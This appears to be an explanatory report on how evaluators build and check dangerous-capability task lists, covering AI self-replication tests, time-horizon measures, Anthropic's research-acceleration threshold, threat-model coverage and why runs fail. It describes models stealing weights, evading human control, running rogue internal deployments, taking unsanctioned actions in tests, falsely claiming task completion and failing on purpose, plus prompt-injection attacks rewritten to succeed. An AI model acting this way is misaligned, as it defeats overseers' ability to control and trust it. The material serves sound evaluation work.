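Evaluators can avoid real targets by having language models simulate the whole environment. In the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), other models simulated the responses of the computers that GPT-6 Astra attacked, so its actions had no real effects. GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. This kind of test can show what a model attempts but not what it can do, because the simulator determines whether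 an attack works and may be wrong about how real software would respond. The results therefore can't support a claim that a model is unable to do something, but they can help evaluators decide how much isolation it needs before they put it on a working range.

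## Building and checking an autonomy task list

Unlike a cyber list, an autonomy list can be based on almost no real incidents. Some models reached real systems during tests in 2026, but those cases provide only a little evidence about how an agent gets out of a test environment and hardly any about how it would pay for its own computers.

Whoever writes an autonomy list therefore has to reason out what a self-sustaining system would need and write a test for each need. If they overlook a route, no incident report will expose the gap. It's also hard to tell which steps are bottlenecks, since nobody has watched many attempts fail.

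### A model that copies and sustains itself

In 2024, METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests leading models, published an example protocol for risks from AI systems that can carry out a harmful project on their own. Under METR's threat model, a person could steal the system's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and instruct it to do damage, so the system doesn't have to escape or have harmful goals. The system could also hire or manipulate people to do what it can't.

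For AISI's *RepliBench* (2025), a set of self-replication tests, the British institute's researchers used a version of fault-tree analysis. They arrived at four capabilities that a model would need to replicate:

- obtaining its own weights from a protected system
- installing itself on new computers
- obtaining money or computing power
- keeping its access to those computers and staying out of human control

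Whether all four are necessary depends on where the attack path starts. A model inside its developer's systems has to get its weights past the company's security. If someone has already stolen the weights, or the developer has released them openly, it hardly matters if the model fails a test of stealing weights.

Rogue agents may also never leave the developer's computers. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) judged it plausible that agents in use at AI companies had both the ability and a motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human knowing. Agents that stay inside the company need neither stolen weights nor money, so a task list written for escape onto the internet would cover this path poorly.

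### A model that automates AI research

In the other main threat model, AI speeds up developers' research, as they want it to, and progress becomes too fast to control, without any attacker being involved. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic considers compounding automated research the most acute version, with an effect like scaling up AI development 1,000 to 10 billion times within a year. Anthropic's concerns include a government gaining a self-reinforcing lead, and models with dangerous goals doing much of the research.

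Research is harder to divide into steps than an escape is. Someone building a task list might include choosing a question, designing an experiment, writing the code, diagnosing failures and deciding what to try next. But in 2024 METR listed as an open question whether doubling the pace of AI progress would take only a few narrow AI abilities or automation of the whole process.

Suppose coding takes half the time in a research project and a model reduces that time to almost nothing. The project then takes about half as long, even if the model fails every test of choosing questions and designing experiments. Failing those tests would be evidence that the model can't replace researchers, but not that it can't double their speed.

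### The step lists of 2024 and 2025

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an early set of self-proliferation tests in 2024. They divided tasks into milestones to measure partial progress, such as when a model rents a server but fails to install a copy of itself there.

RepliBench covers more of the threat model. It has 20 families of tasks, and AISI's announcement gives the number of individual tasks as 65 in its text and 86 in a caption. AISI tested seven leading models:

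| Capability | Example task | Results in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy weights to another server despite security measures | Models struggled against more realistic defences |
| Installing itself on new computers | Create working copies across a network, each able to copy itself again | Models struggled |
| Obtaining resources | Open a cloud-computing account, with simulated email and phone checks | Models were good at using cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency, but failed identity checks |
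| Persistence | Build a system for controlling a network of machines | Models struggled to set up robust, lasting deployments |

The best model scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of the 20 on the hardest versions. The measure was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in only about 7% of single attempts can score 50% on a task, because 1 − 0.93^10 ≈ 0.5. Pass@10 makes sense for tasks an agent can retry, such as opening an account, but less sense for stealing weights, because a failed first attempt might alert the developer.

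AISI presents RepliBench as evidence for inability claims. Under its threat model, a model that can't perform every task probably can't replicate on its own. This holds if every task is necessary, but the tasks within one capability may be alternatives to each other. The models that failed the identity check could handle cryptocurrency and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. Such a model might find a provider that doesn't check identities, or persuade a person to pass the check for it. AISI concluded more narrowly that the models would face serious barriers in traditional finance without human help. It also expected scores on the identity check to improve soon, because better image generators had come out after the tests.

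Models sometimes failed tasks for reasons other than a lack of ability. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks without taking any action, stop early despite instructions, skip parts that seemed ethically dubious, and refuse after noticing that the environment was simulated. Evaluators have to read the records of failed runs to distinguish these cases from real limits on ability.

RepliBench tests the capabilities separately but not the whole process. It also leaves out how the outside world would respond, such as a cloud company closing an account or investigators tracing payments. By the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that models were still better at the early stages, getting money and computers, than at installing and maintaining copies of themselves. AISI added that even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

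### METR's protocol: from steps to levels

METR arranged its tasks by difficulty instead of by step. Each level contains tasks that take a person about four times as long as those in the level below. To score a model, the evaluator averages its success rate within each level and adds up the averages to get L, then converts L to a "horizon" in hours:

H = 4^L / 60

METR illustrated the formula with imaginary models. Two of them are especially useful for seeing what the score hides:

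| Human time | Example task | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 minutes | Answer a quick research question | 100% | 100% |
| 4–15 minutes | Fix a small bug | 97% | 70% |
| 15–60 minutes | Repair a server | 95% | 60% |
| 1–4 hours | Make a convincing phishing site | 85% | 50% |
| 4–16 hours | Replicate a machine-learning paper | 70% | 40% |
| 16–64 hours | Find duplicate payments across currencies and time zones | 0% | 30% |
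| 64–256 hours | Break into a network and turn it into a botnet | 0% | 20% |
| **L** | | 4.5 | 3.7 |
| **H** | | 8.2 hours | 2.8 hours |

Model A scores almost three times as high as model B, but only B ever completes the tasks that take a person weeks. A is better for everyday work, while B is more dangerous if the user is an attacker who needs one botnet and can try ten times. METR tells evaluators to check that success falls as tasks get harder and that the score doesn't depend on a few tasks. These checks wouldn't flag model B, because its success rates fall steadily as tasks get harder.

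METR hoped that a small team could run the protocol in about a month for a few million dollars. It recommended giving the model a computing budget of at least twice what human labour on the task would cost. It also recommended having someone read the record of every run that scored below the maximum.

METR offered only one safety threshold, which it called very conservative. If a model's horizon was below one hour, METR judged that using it, releasing it or scaling it up fourfold was unlikely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe. METR said it couldn't yet defend any other rule for converting scores into precautions. Leading models soon passed one hour, and by April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of nearly two hours on METR's next version of the measure.

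### The time horizon

That version comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long a skilled person takes. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model may finish much faster.

They used 170 tasks. Of these, 66 were single steps of software work lasting up to 30 seconds, 97 were mostly software tasks ranging from a minute to 30 hours, and seven were eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. Skilled professionals attempted most of them, for a total of 2,529 hours. The researchers then fitted a curve for each model:

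P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the S-shaped curve that Ellison and colleagues also used on biology questions, but here t sets each task's difficulty.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to about 110 minutes for o3, doubling roughly every seven months. The task length at which models succeed 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the horizon. If it is five times shorter, a model with o3's horizon completes 80% of 22-minute tasks and, because the curve is symmetric, about 20% of nine-hour tasks. An evaluator who assumes that a model is harmless beyond its horizon would therefore overlook many longer tasks that it can sometimes complete.

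METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon of a little over two hours. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying therefore helps an attacker only on the tasks with mixed results.

### What a general measure gains and loses

Measuring a model's time horizon doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the right steps. If a model can complete many kinds of day-long project, there is reason to worry about threats that are on no list. Time horizons also allow comparisons across years. RepliBench can't show much about a model that passes all its tasks, but designers can extend a general suite just by adding longer ones.

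A 12-hour time horizon on software tasks doesn't show whether a model can carry out the steps of a threat, such as passing an identity check, deceiving an employee or keeping a stolen server running for a month. METR says that horizons in other fields grow at similar rates but start from different levels, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. METR's tasks are also tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but that performance on the messier tasks was improving at a similar rate.

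An evaluator could try to relate a model's time horizon to a threat by estimating how long each necessary step would take a person, then comparing that with the model's horizon on similar work. The result would depend heavily on whose working time the estimate uses. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the staff who maintained it.

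*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A policy that sets a threshold a fixed number of doublings above the current model's horizon could leave a much smaller margin than it seems to.

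*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined METR's figures for how long tasks take people, which are based on successful attempts. Also counting failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The trend is therefore more reliable for planning when to retest than for deciding whether a particular model is under a limit.

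### The general measure saturates too

METR enlarged the suite in January 2026 and re-estimated 14 models on the new tasks (METR, 2026). The results generally fell within the earlier margins of error. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the larger suite as nearly saturated.

Saturation makes the upper end of an estimate very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper figure matters more for a claim that a model can't do something, and 66 hours is more than a week and a half of full-time work. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR more often guessed how long these take humans. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

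Adding tasks is slow because someone has to invent each one, work out how to score it, and pay experts to spend days on it. Running the suite is quicker, though METR still needs at least a week or two to run six attempts at every task and check the successes for cheating.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic had the same problem with its tests of AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of the company's autonomy tests were saturated by February 2026. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for its risk report that month. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily automate entry-level researchers' jobs, and that the risk of its models automating any kind of research was therefore very low.

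Employees see how a model handles the messy parts of a job, which tests tend to leave out. But 16 people are a small sample, and they were judging their own employer's product. Whether a model can replace a junior colleague also differs from how much it speeds up everyone else.

The August 2026 report used more kinds of evidence but was less certain. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its confidence because its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate and no longer captured gains. Claude was writing a large majority of the code that went into Anthropic's products, and research was significantly faster, though Anthropic did not think it was twice as fast yet.

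A new test, CoBench, partly replaced the saturated ones. The model has to find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved in their own work. thezvi reports scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an internal system called Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully substitute for its research staff would score about 85%.

Real problems from the developer's own work are closer to the threat than general programming tasks. But Anthropic removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so the scores understate how many such problems the models can diagnose. Finding the cause of a known fault is only one part of research, so even a score of 85% wouldn't show that a model could choose a worthwhile project.

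Anthropic also tracked an index that combines many benchmarks. Model 2 scored much higher on CoBench but only 1.5 points higher on this index, which is about a month's progress at the usual rate. The blogger suspects that Anthropic didn't give Model 2 a broad set of general skills because it was for internal use. If so, an evaluator who relied on the index would have missed most of the improvement in the ability that this threat model concerns.

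### Measuring the acceleration itself

Anthropic's policy sets its threshold by the pace of progress, not by a test score. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and it is plausible that automation is the cause. Anthropic treats meeting the threshold as an early warning, not as proof that the danger has arrived.

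This approach avoids having to list the steps of research, but by the time anyone can measure a doubled pace, the model has been contributing to it for months.

METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their main finding, that scores on Anthropic's index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With all developers' models included, the figure was 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

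Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. They tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

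Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold is in dispute. In August, the company wrote publicly that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

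Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has told investors only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The wording of the second condition matters. If AI caused 80% of an increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7, which falls short of a doubling. If AI only has to be a plausible main cause, the remaining 20% hardly matters.

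Under METR's 2024 protocol, if the 95% interval includes the threshold, an evaluator should either run more tests until it no longer does or treat the model as over the threshold. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold of 2, and nobody can rerun a year of a company's research to narrow it. By METR's standard, then, Anthropic couldn't claim to be below the threshold.

### Tests of judgement

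*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, is METR's latest update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models remained weaker at work that needs judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, but its staff considered none useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

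These tests fill a gap. Developers can train models most easily on problems whose answers software can check, and evaluators have preferred those problems for the same reason, but software can't check whether a model has chosen a good research direction. However, scores on the new tests depend on the standards of a few expert judges.

The failures are good evidence that models can't yet take over all of AI research, but they do little to rule out models doubling its pace. METR estimated that Anthropic was already improving its models about twice as fast as before, with people still supplying much of the judgement.

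## Measuring how much of a threat model a task list covers

The task lists for biology, cybersecurity and autonomy all leave out steps of their threat models, so anyone who relies on a list needs to know how much is missing. The simplest measure is the share of the threat model's steps that the list tests, though a list with a high share can support a weaker claim than a list with a low one.

### Drawing the threat model

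*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) starts from a capability graph, a diagram whose points are abilities and whose arrows show which abilities depend on or affect others. Evaluators then write tasks for the abilities, use the results to estimate how likely the model is to have each ability, and combine these into an overall estimate for the harmful ability. In practice, evaluators usually don't write the graph down, which makes its gaps hard to see.

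Ordinary arrows can't distinguish the AND and OR combinations described earlier. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) therefore uses a hypergraph, in which one arrow can start from several abilities and applies only when all of them are present. Spera found such joint requirements in 42.6% of 900 records of AI systems using several tools.

To calculate coverage, a builder can write each attack path as the set of steps that an attacker must complete. Where either of two techniques would do, the builder writes two paths. Suppose a thief wants a hospital's patient records, and the threat model has seven steps and three paths:

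| Step | Server path | Backup path | Employee path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Break in through the hospital's website | ✓ | ✓ | |
| 2. Move to the records server | ✓ | | |
| 3. Copy the database | ✓ | | |
| 4. Take over an administrator's account | | ✓ | |
| 5. Download the backups | | ✓ | |
| 6. Impersonate a hospital manager | | | ✓ |
| 7. Persuade an employee to send the records | | | ✓ |

The three paths consist of steps {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5} and {6, 7}. List A tests steps 1 to 5, and List B tests only steps 1 and 6. Each task tests one step, and the model fails every task on both lists.

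### Four measures

Let S be the set of steps in the threat model, T the steps the list tests, P the known paths, and w(s) the weight of step s.

- Step coverage = |T| / |S|
- Weighted coverage = (sum of w(s) over the steps in T) / (sum of w(s) over the steps in S)
- Pair coverage = (pairs of steps on a known path that some task tests together) / (all pairs of steps on a known path)
- Share of paths blocked = (paths in P that contain at least one step in T) / |P|

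The fourth formula assumes that the model fails every task on the list. Deciding how many failed attempts are enough to count a task as failed is a statistical question.

For the weights, suppose that in 100 past thefts, 45 thieves took the server path, 45 took the backup path and 10 took the employee path. Step 1 then has a weight of 90, steps 2 to 5 have 45 each, and steps 6 and 7 have 10 each, for a total of 290.

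| Measure | List A (steps 1–5) | List B (steps 1 and 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Step coverage | 5/7 = 71% | 2/7 = 29% |
| Weighted coverage | 270/290 = 93% | 100/290 = 34% |
| Pair coverage | 0/7 = 0% | 0/7 = 0% |
| Share of paths blocked | 2/3 = 67% | 3/3 = 100% |

List A has no test on the employee path, so it misses a thief who can't get through the website and phones an employee instead. List B has at least one test on every path, but List A still looks much better on the first measure and better still on the second.

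Weighted coverage is useful instead for deciding where to add tests first. It depends heavily on the records behind the weights. If 80 of the 100 thieves had deceived an employee and the other 20 had split evenly between the other two paths, List A's weighted coverage would be 27%.

### Where the weights come from

Builders of cyber task lists can take weights from defenders, who already rank attack techniques to decide what to guard against. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Top ATT&CK Techniques* ranks them by how common they are, whether they are choke points that many attacks pass through, and whether defenders can do much about them. A list builder needs only the first two. According to Microsoft, the prevalence figures came from 1.1 million sightings of 184 techniques between April 2019 and July 2021. That was before chatbots were widely available, so the figures describe attacks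 made without them.

Records are also incomplete. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* compared 22 public sources and found that a third of all techniques, and 85% of the more detailed sub-techniques, appeared in none of them. A technique may be missing because attackers don't use it or because nobody looks for it. Giving an unreported step a small weight is therefore safer than giving it zero.

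Evaluators can also weight steps by how much AI is likely to help with them. Murray and colleagues estimated that AI helps attackers most with running malicious code, causing the final damage and getting into the network, although the estimates varied widely within each tactic. Only about 2% of the tasks in the six public cyber benchmarks discussed earlier cover the final damage. In biology and autonomy, there are too few incidents to set weights by counting them, so the weights have to come from experts.

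### Blocking sets

A set of steps B is a blocking set if it contains at least one necessary step of every known path, meaning B ∩ p is non-empty for every path p in P. Steps 1 and 6 form a blocking set because step 1 is on the server and backup paths and step 6 is on the employee path. Steps 1 to 5 do not, because the employee path contains none of them.

If the model fails List A, the evaluator can argue that it can't get a thief through the server path or the backup path. Failing List B supports the broader claim that it can't get a thief through any known path, even though List B has fewer than half as many tests.

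Network engineers solve the same problem when they work out which links would have to fail to cut off every route between two points. *Methods for Path Set Attribute Calculation in Network Systems* (Fiaschi, Vitucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple method, which is to list every way of picking one step from each path, remove duplicates, and discard any set that contains a smaller one. The hospital example has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 ways to pick, which reduce to ten minimal blocking sets: {1, 6}, {1, 7}, and eight sets of three steps, such as {2, 4, 6}.

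The number of sets grows quickly. In one test network, five routes of 9 to 16 links had 110,974 minimal cuts. The simple method took over 11 minutes to find them, while a better algorithm took less than 15 seconds. *Trust a Few* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind security protocols, notes that finding the smallest such set is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case. But a builder seldom needs the smallest set, and a slightly larger one is better if its steps are easier to test or its results easier to trust.

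List B is also fragile, because if its test of step 1 is faulty, the evaluator has no evidence about two of the three paths. A List C that tests steps 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7 would have the same number of tests as List A and the same step coverage of 71%, but it would test two steps on every path. If a model failed all of List C's tests and one test was faulty, the remaining failures would still block every known path.

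### Paths missing from the threat model

The word "known" in the definition is an important limit. Fiaschi and colleagues give an example in which cutting two links disables all three listed routes through a network. A fourth route stays open, using only links already on the map but in an order that none of the listed routes used.

The same could happen at the hospital if an administrator has reused a password that leaked from another site and the backups are online. The thief could then skip the website and follow the path {4, 5}. Lists A and C have a test on that path, but List B does not. High step coverage is therefore useful even when it doesn't increase the share of known paths blocked, because it makes a list more likely to catch new combinations of known steps.

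A coverage calculation can't account for a path made of steps that nobody listed, such as bribing the company that stores the backups. As *Trust a Few* points out, an analyst has to write a fault tree or an attack tree before anyone can calculate with it.

### When failing a task blocks a path

Even on a known path, a failed task counts as a block only if the step it tests is necessary, the task is no harder than the real step, and the attacker has no other way to do that step.

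People who build task lists can misjudge whether a step is necessary if they describe it too narrowly. For RepliBench, the necessary step is "obtain a server", and passing an identity check is only one way to do it. Builders can test a description by asking a specialist to complete the path without the step as described.

The task must be no harder than the real step, because the evaluator infers from a model's failure at the task that it can't do the real step. If the task is harder, as it can be with ABC-Bench's simulated robot or on a cyber range without internet access, a model could fail the task and still be able to do the real step.

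To support an inability claim, it is therefore better to make the tasks too easy than too hard, by giving the model hints, tools and a clear description of the goal. In *RangeFactory* (2026), a collection of simulated networks, Kimi-K3 completed 15.4% of attacks when it had the least information about the task and 55.7% when it had the most. Failure even with the most information is much stronger evidence of a real limit.

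### An attacker who supplies a step

The condition about other means is easiest to overlook because it concerns the attacker rather than the model. A thief may already know how to break into websites, hire someone who does, buy a tool for it, or use a different AI model for that step.

Spera proves the general point with a minimal example. One party has ability X and another has ability Y. The harm requires both abilities, so neither party can cause it alone. Spera writes about groups of AI agents, but an attacker and a model can complement each other in the same way, and a safety check on the model alone would miss the danger.

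To allow for this, let K be the set of steps that the attacker can do without the model. A failed task then blocks a path only if its step is outside K:

Share of paths blocked = (paths in P that contain at least one step in T but not in K) / |P|

If the thief can supply step 1, the model only has to help with {2, 3}, {4, 5} or {6, 7}. No two of these paths share a step, so a blocking set now needs at least three steps.

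| Steps the thief supplies | List A (1–5) | List B (1, 6) | List C (1, 2, 4, 6, 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 100% | 100% |
| Step 1 | 67% | 33% | 100% |
| Steps 1 and 6 | 67% | 0% | 100% |

List B drops from the strongest possible result to one path in three, even though the tests and the model are the same. List A is unaffected because it tests other steps on the server and backup paths. List C withstands any single substitution for the same reason it withstands any single faulty test. It would fail against a thief who could supply both steps 1 and 2, because it doesn't test step 3.

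Attackers are most likely to find a substitute for a step when they can buy it. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI concluded from a completed practice attack that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. A criminal can supply that access by buying a stolen password. Jackson and colleagues warn that tests often underestimate what a model can do for determined attackers who combine its output with existing tools.

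Builders therefore need an inventory of what each kind of attacker can already do. Gekker and colleagues suggest using such a baseline to set capability thresholds, and the same inventory gives K. Since K differs between attackers, builders should always state which attacker a coverage figure applies to. The same list can block every known path for a novice working alone but one path in three for a criminal group.

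Sometimes K contains every step of a path. If a practised con artist can do steps 6 and 7 without help, for example, no failed task can block the employee path. The con artist could have stolen the records before the model existed, so the theft doesn't count against the model unless the model makes it faster, cheaper or more frequent.

### Testing steps one at a time

Lists A, B and C test each step separately, so none shows whether a model can carry an attack from one step to the next. AISI says even its hardest capture-the-flag puzzles have the same limit. A model that passes every separate test may still lose track of a password it found an hour earlier.

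A model may also fail a step in isolation but complete it during an attack, because an earlier step produced something useful, such as a network diagram. A fair single-step task should therefore include whatever the earlier steps would normally produce.

One way to include chaining in the threat model is to add it as an eighth step on every path. A model that can't chain would then fail on every path, and {8} would be a blocking set by itself. This argument is good for a model that acts alone but poor for misuse, because a person can do the chaining by asking for help with one step at a time and carrying the results forward. In the notation above, step 8 is in K for almost any human attacker.

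*RangeFactory* has 287 ordered attack chains, each set in four networks. It records how often a model finishes the attack and how often it completes the first k objectives in a row, so an evaluator can see where attacks fail. Kimi-K3 finished 55.7% of its runs, GLM-5.2 41.2%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 36.2%.

When a model gets stuck partway through a task, the later steps remain untested, so evaluators should not count them as failures. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computer part of Cooling Tower, AISI's industrial cyber range. Recording the industrial steps as failed would have implied that the model couldn't do them, which the run had not tested. A later version of the model finished the attack.

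Pair coverage roughly measures how much chaining a list tests. The hospital's three paths contain seven pairs of steps: three on the server path, three on the backup path and one on the employee path. No task in the three lists tests both steps of any pair. A single task that takes the model from the website to a copied database would test three pairs, raising pair coverage from 0% to 43%. Such a task tests whether the model can use what one step produces in another, though passing it doesn't guarantee that the model can handle longer sequences.

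### Combinations that no benchmark tests

Pairs can also describe the conditions of an attack. A list might include attacks on monitored networks and attacks on Windows machines, but never an attack on a monitored network of Windows machines.

Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Context*, looked for coverage gaps in tests of prompt injection, an attack that places instructions in material an AI agent reads. They describe each attack by nine properties, each with two possible values. For example, the instruction may be visible to the user or hidden, and it may take effect at once or wait for a condition. The nine properties form 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of values, for a total of 144 combinations.

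Chang and colleagues checked nine benchmarks against this scheme. Together the benchmarks covered the individual values well, but they left 19 of the 144 combinations (13.2%) untested. Of the 36 combinations that involved two of the less common values, such as a hidden instruction that also waits for a condition, 15 were untested, compared with 4 of the other 108.

The number of tests was a poor guide to coverage, because thousands of rewordings of one attack can all test the same combination. One benchmark contains 208,095 different attacks organised around four scenarios.

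Chang and colleagues also took 40 existing attacks that had all failed against an agent running GPT-5.6-Luna and had another model rewrite them. Each new version was written to take effect only once a condition was met, stay on the topic of the user's task, and change the content of the agent's work without adding new actions. Seven of the 40 new versions (17.5%) succeeded. The difference is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose GPT-5.6-Luna partly because it had resisted all the originals. Still, the original 40 attacks alone would have made the agent look safer than it was.

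Software testers have long compromised by testing pairs of factors instead of every combination. NIST, the American standards institute, analysed thousands of software failures and found that most came from one factor or two together, with progressively fewer from three or more. Testing all pairs therefore catches most faults with a small fraction of the tests needed to cover every combination. Nine two-valued properties have 512 complete combinations, but a single well-designed test can cover 36 pairs.

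The same rule may not hold for attacks, because an attack succeeds only if every necessary step works, whereas a combination of two settings can be enough to make a program fail. High pair coverage rules out some gaps but doesn't show that the task list is complete.

Anyone who reports pair coverage has to say how they counted. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, give an example with four yes-or-no settings and four tests. Only two of the six pairs of settings have all four of their combinations tested, so coverage is 33% if only fully tested pairs count. The other four pairs each have at least half their combinations tested, so coverage is at least 67% if every tested combination counts. Chang and colleagues use the second method, which gives higher figures.

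### Checking a list

A builder can check a list in five steps.

Measuring coverage starts with a matrix that has a row for each step and a column for each task. The table of hospital paths already has the rows, so the builder only needs to add the task columns beside the path columns. In each cell, the builder should record not just a tick but whether the task is easier or harder than the real step, and whether the model passed it, failed it or never reached it.

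The builder then looks for empty rows, which are steps that no task tests. An empty row matters most if no other step on its path is tested, so the builder should check each path as well. In List A's matrix, rows 6 and 7 are empty, and they make up the whole employee path. The builder should also check any task that matches no row, because it may be irrelevant or may belong to a step missing from the threat model.

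The next step is to ask outsiders for missing paths, showing them the attacker, the starting point and the harm, but not the existing paths. If two groups work separately, the capture-recapture method described earlier gives a rough estimate of how many paths both have missed. Software can list every route through the known steps, which would have found the fourth route in the network example, but it can't supply new steps. Balesni and colleagues recommend involving a diverse set of experts but acknowledge that there is no agreed procedure for ensuring a threat model is complete.

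The builder should then compare the threat model with new incidents, writing down each incident's steps, their order, and whether the person or the model carried out each one. The division of work between person and model can change quickly. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations within a month in early 2025. By November 2025, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored group whose AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

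Finally, decide in advance which events will require a revision. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, expects capability thresholds to change through regular reassessment as society adapts to AI. A fixed date for the next review is useful, but some events shouldn't wait for it:

- An incident follows a path that is not in the threat model.
- A new tool, service or open-weight model lets attackers supply a step they previously couldn't.
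- An outsider proposes a path that specialists find plausible.
- The developer gives the model new abilities to act, such as internet access or control of laboratory equipment.
- A model passes a task in the blocking set, or the evaluators find that one of those tasks was faulty.

After any of these events, the builder should recalculate the share of paths blocked for each attacker. Jackson and colleagues recommend a Bayesian network for similar updates, in which each point in the graph has probabilities and software adjusts the related ones when new evidence arrives. If the list is short, a single event can invalidate the claim. For example, if a new model passes List B's test of step 1, which was the only block on the server and backup paths, the evaluator has to test steps 2 to 5 before saying anything further about those paths.

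## Deciding what a run of failed attempts shows

Failing a task rules out an attack path only if the model failed because it lacks the ability. Models fail for many other reasons, so an evaluator has to find out why each run failed before counting failures.

### Failures with other causes

METR (2024) published guidelines for sorting failures by whether better capability elicitation would remove them. A failure is "spurious" if a small fix would remove it on almost any task, as with a refusal or a bug that cuts off the instructions. It is "real" if there is no obvious fix, as when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. Other failures are easy to fix on one task, but the fix causes problems on other tasks. For example, an agent that checks every step may run out of budget on a long task, but one that checks less may make more mistakes on a short task.

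According to METR, an attentive person without expert knowledge can usually spot a spurious failure caused by a model's habits, and the same failure recurs in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard a task is, it probably has a bad habit that training can correct, but if it also overestimates the difficulty at times, it more likely has poor judgement. METR called its recommendations informed guesses because it had not tested them in a full evaluation.

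| Cause | What the record of the run shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines, or does part of the work and suggests that someone else finish it | Test a version with fewer refusals |
| Broken environment | Missing files, crashed services or failed downloads | Have a person do the task in the same environment |
| Missing tool | The model calls a tool that does not exist or builds a clumsy substitute | Add the tool and run again |
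| Too small a budget | The run stops at the limit | Raise the limit and run again |
| Wrong grader | A correct answer, or a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction, scores zero | Grade failed answers by hand |
| Poor prompt | The model misunderstands the goal or the answer format in the same way each time | Try several independently written prompts |

A model may also fail deliberately, and the record can then look like that of a genuine failure.

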